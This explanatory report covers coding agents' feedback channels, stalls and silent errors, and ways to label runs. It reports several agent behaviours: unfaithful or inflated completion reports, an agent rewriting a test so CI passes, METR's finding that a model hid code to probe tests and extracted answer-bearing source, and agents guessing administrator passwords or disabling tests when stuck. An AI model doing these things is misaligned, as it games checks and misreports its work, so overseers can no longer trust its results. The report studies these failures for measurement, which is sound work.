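# When coding agents lose feedback: stalls and silent errors in production codebases

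## How coding agents get feedback in a production repository

A coding agent is a large language model that works on software by repeatedly reading files, editing code and running commands until it decides it is done. Older coding assistants completed a line or a block while a programmer typed, whereas an agent takes on a whole task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and returns a change, often with nobody watching while it works. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent are examples.

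Language models can write code that looks right but is wrong, so an agent depends on outside evidence about its work. This evidence can come from the compiler, tests, reviewers, or users who hit errors after release. Each of these is a feedback channel. In a small project, most channels are on one machine and respond within seconds, but in a production repository, which holds software that an organisation runs for real users, many are slow or inaccessible to the agent, and some are missing.

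### The agent loop and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the mechanism in OpenAI's product. The software around the model combines the user's request, instructions and a list of tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model can reply with a tool call, such as a shell command that runs a test. The software then runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message to the user, which ends the turn. That message may be a question rather than a report of finished work.

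The harness is the software that supplies the tools and context, runs the commands and ends the run. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the term in the same sense, and illustrates the loop with an agent that runs the test suite, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 7,745 published agent traces on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects. They found an average of 8.8 test runs per task, ranging from 2 to 19 across agents and models.

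The basic loop does not check that the work is correct before stopping. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary run stops when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. A harness can add another condition, such as requiring a test command to pass, but someone has to build that check.

The model also receives only what the harness puts into its prompt. If a test fails on a server, the agent gets no feedback until software copies the result into the conversation. The context window limits how much text the model can process at once. When it fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary that may omit detailed early instructions. This matters more as runs get longer, and OpenAI's *Harness engineering* reports single runs of more than six hours.

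### Pull requests, monorepos and continuous integration

An agent first edits its own copy of the code. To get those edits into the shared version, the agent or its harness opens a pull request, a proposed change that the project's integrators review and then merge or close (*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, 2026).

A new pull request normally triggers continuous integration (CI), the automatic builds, tests and other checks that run when someone pushes a change to the shared repository. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) describes how GitHub Actions, a leading CI service, organises these checks. A push triggers a workflow, and each run of the workflow is called a build. A build consists of jobs, such as compilation, testing or static analysis (inspecting code without running it), which can run on different operating systems. Each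 job produces an outcome and a log, and anyone who wants to know why a job failed has to read its log.

Many large companies keep their code in monorepos, single repositories that hold many services and the libraries they share. *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Uber as having over four thousand engineers, thousands of services, and hundreds of millions of lines of code in six major monorepos. A bad change that reaches the main branch can break the local builds of people who had nothing to do with it. Uber therefore uses a merge queue, which tests each change together with conflicting changes ahead of it and merges only what passes. A change that works on its own can still fail in the queue because of a colleague's earlier change.

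### The feedback channels in order

This table lists the checks a change goes through, in roughly the order they happen, for an agent with a command line and a working build environment.

| Channel | What it can detect | Usual delay | Can the agent start it? | Can the agent read the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler and type checker | Syntax errors, missing names, mismatched types | Seconds; minutes or more for a large build | Yes | Yes, as command output |
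| Local tests | Wrong behaviour that a test covers | Seconds for one test; minutes to hours for a full suite | Yes, if the services that the tests need are available | Yes, as command output |
| CI | Breakage elsewhere in the repository or on other platforms; violations of project rules | Minutes to hours; overnight for some suites | Indirectly, by pushing; sometimes a person must approve first | Only if the harness fetches statuses and logs |
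| Review bots | Suspicious code, missing cases, departures from convention | Usually minutes | Usually, by opening a pull request | Only if the harness passes on the comments |
| Human reviewers | A poor design, or a change that nobody wanted | Hours to days | It can ask for a review | Only if the harness passes on the comments |
| Production | Effects on real users, data and load | Hours to weeks after the merge | Rarely; release normally follows human approval | Only with access to logs, metrics or error reports |

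Compilers give an agent its quickest and most exact feedback, but only about a narrow range of mistakes. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested a coding agent on business tasks in a company-management system. Bad imports and incorrect field names raised exceptions that the agent could act on, but breaches of company policy did not. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not the outcome was right.

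Tests go further and check what the program does, but only where someone has written one. They also need more setup. Lin and colleagues list the right language version, installed dependencies, databases and external services, and note that a comprehensive suite can take from several minutes to hours. An agent with limited time or budget has good reason to run a few tests and leave the rest to CI.

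CI can also enforce rules that compilers don't check. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gives examples from mature projects, such as rules that limit which layers of the program may depend on which others, ban console output in service code, and require a test for every new command. CI can be fast. In Ge and Zhang's data on about 4.9 million builds from 1,960 open-source Java projects in 2023 and 2024, the median waiting time was 2 minutes for builds that nobody reran. Company repositories are often slower. After engineers at Uber improved the scheduling of its merge queue in July 2024, 95th-percentile waits averaged between 10 and 19 minutes, depending on the monorepo. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) comes from a company with over 40,000 repositories, the largest of which take up to 100 commits a day. Running every test after every commit is impractical there,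 so the company collects tests during the day and runs them in a nightly batch.

Waiting for approval can delay feedback more than running the workflows does. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, CI workflows do not run by default when the Copilot agent pushes a change. A person must first approve them by clicking a button, because workflows can have access to secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges that this slows feedback and introduces a setting that lets administrators skip the approval. Ge and Zhang measured how long such approvals take in a dataset where the rule applied to first-time contributors. Across 102,878 builds, the median wait was 1.5 hours and the mean was 20 hours, so some builds must have waited for days.

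Coding agents also get feedback from reviewers, many of which are now models. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) describes tools such as CodeRabbit and Sourcery that comment on individual lines and post review decisions. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agent and human pull requests within the same repositories and found a recorded review on 71% of the agents' pull requests. Of those reviewed, 58% had reviews from agents only, 34% from both agents and people, and 8% from people only. Some maintainers read a change without leaving a comment, so human oversight is probably more common than these figures show. Still, an approval may be one model's opinion of another model's work. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the same score means different things when it comes from a test suite, a model acting as judge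 or a developer.

Production data arrives last, usually after the run that wrote the change has ended. A later run can use the data if someone sets up a way to deliver it. CNCF's *When AI agents become contributors* (2026), about the open-source project KubeStellar, describes an hourly query of production analytics that files an issue whenever errors spike. OpenAI provides some of this evidence earlier by giving Codex logs, metrics and traces from a copy of the application running in the development environment. Before delivering a change, the agent can then check that a service starts in under 800 milliseconds.

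### Five ways feedback can be unavailable

A repository can have a feedback channel that gives the agent no useful feedback on a particular run. There may be no check for the code in question, or the agent may be unable to run the check. The check may not have finished, its result may be somewhere the agent can't read, or the result may be wrong or about something else. All five problems are more likely in a monorepo.

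The simplest reason an agent lacks feedback is that the repository lacks checks. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, a report on automated changes across thousands of software components, gives little or no test coverage as one reason why agents deliver faulty changes, including some that pass CI. Shared code makes the problem worse, because an edit to a common library can alter the behaviour of dozens of services, and the library's own tests may not cover how a given service uses it.

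Whether a check can run depends on the agent's environment. Large codebases depend on private packages, which an agent in an isolated container may lack the credentials to download. GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* warns of this problem and adds that if a setup step fails, Copilot skips the remaining steps and starts work with whatever is already set up. A test for one service may also need three other services and a database running. Hardware can also limit which checks run. The Copilot agent cannot use macOS machines, and Spotify's checks ran only on Linux when it wrote its report, so they did not cover its iOS applications.

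An agent misses the result of a slow check if its run ends before the check finishes. *Practical Pipeline-Aware Regression Test Optimization for Continuous Integration* (2025), which draws on a monorepo at the carmaker BMW, states that the number of necessary test executions tends to grow with the square of the codebase's size. Nightly batches, merge queues and workflows awaiting approval can also delay results until after the agent has written its closing message. The agent then sees those results only if the harness waits for them or starts a new turn.

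Some test results never reach the agent. BMW runs different tests before and after a change enters the shared code, and the later ones report to a system that an agent may have no access to. Spotify's background agent could run builds and tests inside its own container, but having it act on the CI checks of its pull requests was still a plan at the time of the report. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found more CI and test failures among agents' unmerged pull requests than among merged ones, and it recommends validating changes against CI before opening a pull request. That advice helps only if the agent can run those checks and see the results. Access alone may not be enough. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (Huang, da Costa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which build notifications were often verbose and mixed the output of several tasks, which confused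 human developers. For an agent, such a log also takes up space in the context window.

Feedback that arrives on time and in readable form can still mislead. A flaky test passes or fails unpredictably on unchanged code. In the projects Ge and Zhang studied, developers reran 52,610 builds for reasons other than approval, and 68% of these changed outcome in at least one job with no change to the code. Developers rerun builds they already distrust, so that share does not apply to builds in general. The flaky builds found this way make up about 0.7% of all builds in the data. This is a minimum, because flakiness goes unnoticed when nobody reruns the build. A single rerun can also miss flakiness, since 10,406 of the flaky builds needed more than one before the outcome changed.

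Other failures are real but caused by someone else's change. Huang and colleagues drew a random sample of 383 build failures from seven Apache projects and found 45 that developers had explicitly marked as unrelated to the change under test. Developers took a median of 2.4 to 8.4 hours to reach that conclusion, depending on the project, measured in elapsed time rather than hours worked. An agent faced with such a failure may spend its run trying to fix code that was never broken. This will happen more often when more people push to the same repository at once.

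The opposite error is a false pass, where a check passes although the change is wrong. In Lin and colleagues' controlled runs of Claude Code and Codex, 81% to 100% of the failed repairs had passed the tests the agent chose to run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) separates two questions that are often merged when a check passes: whether the check ran properly on the intended version of the code, and whether it can tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. Both are harder to establish in large codebases because their build and test paths are, in Jarmak's words, "too slow or too partial to run in full on every change".

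### Stalls and silent errors

Two of a run's six possible outcomes are the failures that matter most when feedback is unavailable. One is the stall, in which the run stops making progress before the task is done and the agent doesn't tell anyone what it needs. The agent may wait for the result of a CI run that nobody has approved, or keep repeating the same failing command. *Wink* (2026), a study of coding agents in everyday use, describes runs stuck repeating actions with little or no progress.

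The other failure is the silent error, in which the agent delivers a wrong change as finished, without warning that it is wrong or unchecked. The damage can spread beyond one pull request. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of twenty requests drawn from the histories of real repositories. Agents that could complete most of the requests one at a time completed only about half of the chains, because they built later work on mistakes they had not noticed.

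## Sorting agent runs into stalls, silent errors and other outcomes

Stalls and silent errors can be counted reliably only if two people who read the same run give it the same label. They can do this by answering four questions in order. Did the agent deliver a change? Is the change correct according to an independent verdict, from tests or reviewers that the agent neither chose nor influenced? Does the agent's report match what it checked? If the agent stopped without delivering a change, did it explain why? The answers sort runs into six outcomes: verified success, unverified success, visible failure, silent error, reported stop and stall.

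### The four questions

An agent delivers a change when it hands over edits and presents the requested work as complete. This includes a finished patch with a note that a test did not run, but not a draft branch that the agent describes as unfinished. Labellers therefore have to read the agent's closing message as well as the code.

Sometimes the right answer is to change nothing. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents edited the correct code anyway in 60% to 90% of runs, depending on the model. When an agent tells the user that no change is needed, labellers should judge that answer as they would a patch.

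Submitting a patch is little evidence that the patch is correct. Mehta also ran each of the four models five times on each of 50 SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 submitted a patch on every run, but only 44% of its runs passed the project's tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted on 70% of runs and solved 50%, so ranking the two by submission rate would have put the weaker one first. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five of GPT-5's patches failed. Its wrong patches for a task tended to resemble each other, so rerunning the agent and comparing its answers would not have exposed the mistake.

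A success message from the harness doesn't independently confirm that a run succeeded, so *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), which tested agents on packages they could not obtain, ignored such messages. Whether a pull request was merged or rejected is also a poor measure of the agent's success. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 353 rejected pull requests from agents and found a clear agent failure in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Of 364 merged pull requests, 79.1% showed neither a round of feedback nor a commit by the reviewer, so a merge doesn't show how closely anyone read the code.

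Labellers therefore need to run tests that the agent neither wrote nor changed, or ask someone to review the change against the task. Either check must be based on what the software is supposed to do. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, gives the example of a shop that takes 10% off orders over $40. An agent might instead apply the discount to individual items over $40, and the code would run without an error but charge the wrong price. If nobody can reliably judge a run, labellers should mark it "no verdict" and leave it out of the six outcomes until someone can.

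To compare the report with the checks, labellers need the run's log. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides rules that work well here. A claim is faithful if the records support its scope, its conditions and the version of the code it refers to, and unfaithful if the records contradict it or it goes beyond what they establish. A missing test alone does not make a claim unfaithful, and a claim that the records cannot settle stays unresolved. Yang and colleagues applied these rules to 435 reports from logged sessions in public repositories and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them.

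An agent's completion report can be faithful even if the change later turns out to be wrong. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, counts a report as unsupported only when the run's records contradict it. A later failure on hidden tests is not enough, because the agent may have described weak tests accurately. In one unsupported report, GPT-5.6 Sol claimed that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Labellers should therefore check which version each test ran on. *FeatureArc* (2026) has two labels worth reusing: the strongest check the agent ran (relevant tests, unrelated tests, a manual check, a build only, or nothing) and the result of its last test command.

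If the agent delivered nothing, labellers should next check whether it told anyone what it needed. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) planted obstacles, such as a read-only source folder, in repair tasks that were otherwise solvable. The paper expects a useful handoff to describe the obstacle, the agent's progress and checks, the help it needs, and the condition under which work can resume. A model graded 3,149 of the agents' handoff tickets and rated the description of the obstacle complete in 99.7% of them, but the account of progress incomplete in 35.7%. If a ticket names the obstacle and the help needed, the run is not a stall, because someone can act on the ticket. Labellers should still mark the ticket as incomplete if it omits what the agent left unchecked, because the next person may assume that untested edits work.

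A run that ends without any such message is a stall, even if it did no damage. On one task in Mehta's study, Gemini repeated the same search and read commands until it reached the 250-step limit in all five runs, and it never edited a file. Mehta calls the failure honest because it produced no wrong patch, but the user still doesn't learn what the agent needed. Some studies leave such runs out. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims of success with the real outcome in AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. It analyzed 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had recorded success or failure, and excluded 3,120 runs that stopped without recording a status. Most or all of the excluded runs would be stalls under these rules.

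### One change, six outcomes

Suppose a team asks an agent to change a shared library's timeout setting from seconds to milliseconds. A billing service that uses the library sets its timeout to 30. The agent must change that value to 30,000, or the service will give up on each request after 30 milliseconds instead of 30 seconds. The local tests use a mock, a stand-in for the real payment server, which replies instantly, so they pass with either value. Only an integration test in CI, which calls a real server, shows the fault.

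| Outcome | How to recognise it | In the timeout example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | The change is right. The agent ran a check that could have exposed the fault, and reported the result accurately. | The agent updates the billing service, waits for the integration test to pass, and reports that it passed. |
| Unverified success | The change is right, but the agent ran no such check or misreported it. | The agent updates the billing service, runs only the mock tests, and finishes. The integration test passes later. |
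| Visible failure | The change is wrong, and a failed check or the agent's own report warns the person who has to accept it. | The agent misses the billing service and reports that it is done. The integration test turns CI red before anyone merges. |
| Silent error | The change is wrong, and that person gets no warning. | The agent misses the billing service and reports that it is done. The integration test runs only at night, and a reviewer merges in the afternoon. |
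| Reported stop | The agent does not deliver, but states accurately what is missing and what it did not check. | The agent cannot start the integration test. It saves its edits as a draft, explains that the mock cannot tell the units apart, and asks someone to run the test. |
| Stall | The agent does not deliver, and does not tell anyone what it needs. | The agent saves a draft and keeps asking CI for a result until its budget runs out. Nobody knows that the test is waiting for approval. |

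Both successful runs produced the same code, but the agent had less evidence that it was correct in the run with mock tests, because those tests would have passed even if the agent had left out the billing service. A team that counts both runs as proof that its checks work won't expect those checks to let a wrong change through.

A visible failure and a silent error can also contain identical code and come with the same confident message, differing only in whether the integration test finished before the merge. Labellers therefore need to judge every run at the same point, and the sensible one is when somebody accepts the change. A test that fails that night proves the change wrong, but too late to warn the person who accepted it.

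An agent can make a silent error without saying anything false. If it reports only that the mock tests pass, the report is true, but the reviewer doesn't learn that the important test never ran. More often, the agent claims more than a real result supports. Yang and colleagues describe a plugin that passed a startup test with a mock client in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. They suggest that the agent should have reported the mock result and added that startup in the real application remained to be checked. The broken plugin would then have been a visible failure instead of a silent error.

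### Spotify's three failure modes

Spotify sorts its background agents' failures more simply, by how far a change gets. It considers an agent's failure to produce a pull request a minor annoyance, because an engineer can make the change by hand. A pull request that fails CI is more frustrating, since an engineer must decide whether to repair half-broken code. The most serious failure is a pull request that passes CI but does the wrong thing. Such changes are hard to spot in review when an agent edits thousands of components, and they can break production if someone merges them.

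Spotify blames faulty pull requests on poor test coverage, agents that change things outside the scope of the prompt, and agents that cannot work out how to run the builds and tests.

The ranking makes sense, and most of it carries over. A pull request that fails CI because of its own changes is a visible failure. One that passes CI but is wrong is usually a silent error, although it becomes a visible failure if the agent warned that it had left something unchecked. However, the scheme puts all runs that produce no pull request in one category, so it doesn't separate reported stops from stalls. That may not matter much when an engineer can easily take over, but it matters more when someone is waiting for the result or the agent keeps trying things after it gets stuck. When Chen and colleagues set an obstacle that needed outside help and provided no dedicated tool for requesting it, Gemini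 3.5 Flash made at least one unsafe request in 18.0% of runs. Across the models they tested, such requests included guessing administrator passwords and disabling tests.

Spotify's categories also leave out the agent's report, changes that were right by luck, and pull requests whose CI has not run. The counts also depend on the harness. Spotify runs its own checks before the agent opens a pull request, and if one fails, the harness shows the user an error instead of opening the pull request. Adding a check can therefore prevent a pull request that would have failed CI, even though the agent wrote the same code. That run counts as a reported stop in the six-outcome scheme if the error message explains what failed.

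### Rules for the hard cases

A team should agree on how to label borderline cases before it starts counting, because those are the ones people usually disagree about. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, two annotators labelled the reasons for rejecting pull requests and at first reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.55, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. After they discussed their disagreements and refined the categories, kappa rose to 0.91 across 100 pull requests.

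Silent errors are reasonably easy to agree on. In *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (2026), two annotators separately judged 60 suspected silent failures in security repairs and agreed on 54 (90%). The kappa was 0.74, which implies that they would have agreed on about 62% by chance.

Agreement falls as the categories get finer. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.80 for three broad categories of failed edits, and 0.71 and 0.68 at two finer levels. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied problems that developers had raised in 20,574 real sessions. Their two annotators agreed 92% of the time on whether a problem had been resolved, but only 65% of the time on its cause. It is therefore better to label the outcome before looking for the cause.

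Labellers should judge the change against the whole task, with no partial credit, and then look at what the agent claimed. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent had to replace text fields with dropdowns. It updated one form and the backend, passed a build and reported that all the changes were in place, but other controls on the page still used text fields. This was a silent error. With the same code, it would have been a reported stop if the agent had said that those controls still needed to be changed.

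An agent can also stop too soon. In ten of Chen and colleagues' runs, the agent asked for help and left an empty patch, although the sandbox would have recovered after two failed calls. These still count as reported stops because a person can read the message and restart the work. Marking them as avoidable helps a team distinguish an agent that gives up too early from one that is careful.

A run is a stall if the agent is waiting for an approval that nobody knows about, but not if it has delivered its change or asked the reviewer a clear question, because the reviewer is then responsible for the delay. A delivered change without a verdict stays pending until a date the team set in advance, when the labellers should obtain a verdict themselves. They should not treat a reviewer's silence as a judgement on the code. In the sample of 600 rejected pull requests in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*,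 228 closed without any meaningful human review.

When the reviewer does reply, the next round should get its own label. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) calls it "ghosting" when an agent abandons a pull request after human feedback. If the harness passes the comments to the agent and the agent neither revises the change nor answers, that round is a stall, even though the previous round ended in a delivery.

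A CI test can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's change, so labellers should run the same test on the code without that change. An agent should also run this baseline test before dismissing a failure as unrelated. *FeatureArc* records whether an agent's claim that a failure is unrelated is supported by a baseline test, has no support, or contradicts the log.

A correct change with a false report is still a success, but the false report needs a separate mark. One of the agents in Yang and colleagues' study created four real to-do files but reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14, when it was 10. A false claim about a check is more worrying. An agent that makes the right timeout change but falsely says it ran the integration test gets the label "unverified success", plus a mark for misreporting. If the change is wrong and the agent makes the same claim, the result may be a silent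 error. Tang and colleagues found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of the problems they studied, and that share grew over time even as the overall rate of problems fell.

The most difficult runs to sort are those in which the agent tampered with its own check. Suppose the agent misses the billing service and then edits the integration test so that it passes. CI is green, but the result is no longer independent evidence because the agent changed the test. Labellers should restore the original test and run it again. If it fails and nobody had been warned, the run is a silent error. If the change is correct despite the tampering, the run is an unverified success and should be marked for tampering. Advani mentions a related category from other researchers, "corrupt success", in which an agent reaches the right result by breaking the rules of the task.

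The choice of rule can change a result completely. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on its attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a human would need, not how long the agent runs. METR detected more cheating than it had in any other public model on the same harness. For example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests, and extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

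| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though all three come from the same runs of the same model. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. A team that labels its own runs faces the same problem on a smaller scale. It should choose its rule for cheating before it sees the results, and publish the number of affected runs so that others can recalculate the totals under a different rule.

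## Why agents stall at CI and review, and how to find the cause

Most stalls look the same from outside, with an open pull request and no activity. The cause may be the model, the harness, the CI infrastructure, or a person who hasn't clicked a button, and a fix for one rarely helps with the others. An investigator can find the cause by looking up the last event in the run's log, working out what should have happened next, and identifying who or what was responsible for it. The evidence is usually spread across the agent's session log, the list of CI runs, and the pull request's timeline, so the investigator needs access to all three.

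### Nothing wakes the agent

If an agent ends its turn after pushing a change, it is no longer running when CI finishes, so it can't respond to a failed test until something starts a new turn.

Products differ in what starts the agent working on a failed check. GitHub's *One-click fixes for failing Actions with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes a button that a person can click on a failed run's log page to have the Copilot agent work on the failure. Codegen's competing agent starts automatically when checks fail. Anthropic makes automatic starting optional. Its *Use Claude Code on the web* describes auto-fix, which subscribes a session to events on a pull request so that Claude investigates each failed check or review comment and pushes a fix if one is clear. Someone has to turn auto-fix on for each pull request. According to Anthropic's *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge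 to Claude Code on desktop*, the desktop version also keeps auto-fix separate from monitoring, so a developer can see a failed check in the app while the agent does nothing about it.

Auto-fix also needs the Claude GitHub App on the repository, because GitHub sends events through the app. Developers can connect Claude to GitHub more quickly by copying a credential from their terminal. This lets sessions read the code and push branches, but without the app they receive no events. An organisation that enables the quicker setup also skips the prompt to install the app, so a whole team could be missing events without realising it.

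Even with the app installed, GitHub sends no event when a change to the main branch creates a merge conflict, so auto-fix can't react until someone opens the session and asks for a rebase. This probably matters most in a busy monorepo, where other people's changes land all day.

In the logs, this kind of stall appears as a push, a closing message, a CI result some minutes later, and then no further activity. How to label the run depends on the closing message. If the agent presented the change as complete and a check then failed before the merge, the run is a visible failure. If the agent said it would fix whatever CI found but was never resumed, the run is a stall, because nobody knows that the fix isn't coming.

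### When a push starts CI on GitHub

Sometimes an agent gets no CI result because CI never ran. On GitHub, whether CI runs depends partly on who pushed the change and with which credential. An agent running inside a GitHub Actions workflow can push with the GITHUB_TOKEN, a credential GitHub supplies to workflows. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* explains that most events caused with this token don't start a new workflow, which prevents workflows from triggering each other endlessly.

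Pull requests are now an exception. GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) announced in June that pull requests from the github-actions bot can run CI once a person with write access approves. Before that, these pull requests couldn't run CI, so people could accidentally merge them without it. Companies that host GitHub themselves may still have the old behaviour. The Enterprise Server 3.20 version of GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* doesn't list the exception.

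The current rules on GitHub's own service are as follows.

| How the change arrives | Does CI start? |
|---|---|
| The Copilot agent pushes to its pull request | By default, only after a person approves. An administrator can remove this requirement. |
| A workflow opens or updates a pull request with the GITHUB_TOKEN | GitHub creates the run, but a person with write access must approve it. |
| A workflow pushes to a branch with the GITHUB_TOKEN | The push itself starts nothing. |
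| A workflow opens or updates a pull request with a GitHub App token or a personal access token | Yes, automatically. |
| An outside contributor opens a pull request from a fork (their own copy of the repository) | It may need a maintainer's approval, depending on the settings. |
| The change touches only files that the workflow's filters exclude | No. |

When a run is waiting for approval, the agent can only ask a person to approve it. GitHub deletes runs that have waited for more than 30 days, according to its *Approving workflow runs from forks*. Someone who investigates an old pull request may therefore find no run and wrongly conclude that the push never triggered one.

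Removing the approval step gets rid of the wait, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code from Copilot could then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. It advises reviewers to look especially closely at changes to the workflow files. Where CI has access to valuable secrets, it is safer to keep the approval step and notify a named person each time a run needs approval.

When GitHub skips a workflow because of a filter (the last row of the table), the workflow's check stays "Pending", and if the repository requires that check, nobody can merge the pull request. Monorepos are prone to this because they often run a service's tests only when files in that service's folder change. An agent told to wait for every check will wait until its budget runs out.

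Tests can also fail to start on very large changes. When a change touches more than 3,000 files, GitHub starts a path-filtered workflow only if one of the first 3,000 files matches the filter. An agent that renames a function across a whole monorepo could exceed that limit.

A pending check can mean that CI is slow, that a person needs to approve the run, or that the check will never run. The list of workflow runs for that exact commit usually shows which, because it will have a run in progress, a run awaiting approval, or no run at all.

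### Lack of access and slow CI

Developers often complain that an agent is "waiting for CI" without saying whether CI is slow or the agent can't see the result. VirtusLab's *Agent is blind*, a guide from a software consultancy, separates the two problems because fixing one doesn't fix the other. Faster tests can shorten an 18-minute build, but an agent that can't read the result will still need access to it.

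Timestamps show which problem a team has. Suppose an agent pushes at 10:00, a maintainer approves the CI run at 11:30, and the tests finish at 11:42. The agent runs its next command at 14:00, after a developer has noticed the failure and pasted the log into the session. Of those four hours, approval took 90 minutes, CI took 12, and getting the result to the agent took 138, so making the tests twice as fast would have saved six minutes.

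If most of the time falls between the CI result and the agent's next action, the next step is to check whether the agent tried to read the result. A permission error means the agent lacks a credential. If it never tried, it may have had no suitable tool, or no instruction to use one. VirtusLab recommends giving the agent read-only access through GitHub's command-line tool and explicitly telling it to check CI after every push. It claims that agents with access but no such instruction won't check, but it offers no measurements.

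The check also has to cover the right version of the code. VirtusLab suggests a command that fetches the latest run on the agent's branch. If the newest push didn't start a run, that command returns the result for an earlier commit. The agent may then mistake an old pass for approval of its new change, which would turn a stall into a silent error. Comparing the run's commit identifier with that of the push avoids this.

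If the delay falls between the start and end of the CI run, the cause is slow CI. The agent's log may show repeated status queries during the run. A harness can avoid these by letting the turn end and starting a new one when the result arrives. The agent can also catch some failures before it pushes. The Copilot agent can run tests and linters (tools that check code against style and safety rules) in its own environment. GitHub advises teams to put clear instructions for running them in the repository, because the agent is then most likely to run them.

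### Expired credentials, rate limits and lost sessions

Some agents lose their access partway through a run. VirtusLab gives the example of an agent whose access token expires while it works on a task for 12 hours over several sessions. The log then shows CI queries that succeeded at first and later failed with authentication errors. If the queries failed from the start, it is more likely that nobody granted the agent access.

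Rate-limit errors are harder to trace to one run because several runs may share the limit. Claude Code's cloud sessions draw on the same allowance as all other use of Claude in the account. A developer who starts ten tasks at once can exhaust the allowance for all of them, and each log will show the same error at about the same time.

A session can also end while the agent is waiting. Anthropic reclaims the virtual machine behind a cloud session after a period of inactivity. Reopening the session restores the conversation, but not shell commands that were still running. If one of those commands was waiting for CI, the conversation still contains the agent's statement that it is waiting, although no process is. GitHub stops a stuck Copilot session running on GitHub Actions after an hour. GitHub suggests retrying by assigning the issue again or repeating the comment the agent was answering.

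These problems also occur in public repositories. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, read the discussions of 306 rejected bug fixes from Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude. In 23 of them (7.5%) the agent had failed, become unreachable or produced erroneous output, and in three more (1.0%) it had hit a rate limit. A developer closed one pull request after guessing that Devin's session "may have died". The agent-failure category also includes pull requests with no commits, so it mixes lost sessions with other faults.

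Network restrictions tend to leave a clearer record. When the firewall around the Copilot agent blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request, listing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. If the address belongs to a package server, a missing package may explain why the agent couldn't run the tests itself.

### Full context and repeated repairs

An agent that can read CI output may read too much of it. A long build log makes the harness summarise the conversation sooner, and Claude Code's cloud sessions summarise it even before the context window is full. If the summary omits the error message or the failed repairs, the agent has to restart its diagnosis. The agent's log then shows a summary step, after which the agent reopens the same files or repeats an earlier repair. Giving the agent only the failed step's output reduces the risk, and Claude Code users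 can ask for a summary that keeps the test output.

Agents also repeat failing commands when their context is intact, as Gemini did in Mehta's study until it reached its step limit. The cause can be the harness rather than the model. Kiro's *The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)* describes one case involving Amazon's coding agent. More than a quarter of the agent's text searches failed without an error because the search tool's description left out a detail about how to write the pattern. The agent took about five extra turns to recover from each failed search. Adding one line to the description cut the share of incorrect patterns from 26.1% to 0.3%.

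In the second example, the agent kept trying to run tests in another folder with commands that first changed to that folder. Kiro's shell tool rejects any command that changes folder, so they all failed. A developer who read a single run might have concluded that the model couldn't run tests.

Comparing runs helps to tell these causes apart. If the same command fails in many unrelated tasks, the cause is probably the tool or its description. If only one task is affected, running the test without the agent's change helps to narrow down the cause. A test that still fails suggests a problem with the infrastructure or a colleague's change. If the test fails only with the agent's change, and the agent has received the relevant part of the log, then several pushes that end in the same failure suggest that the model can't solve the problem. Another attempt is unlikely to help, so some harnesses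 limit the number of retries (Codegen's default is three).

### Unanswered questions and undelivered comments

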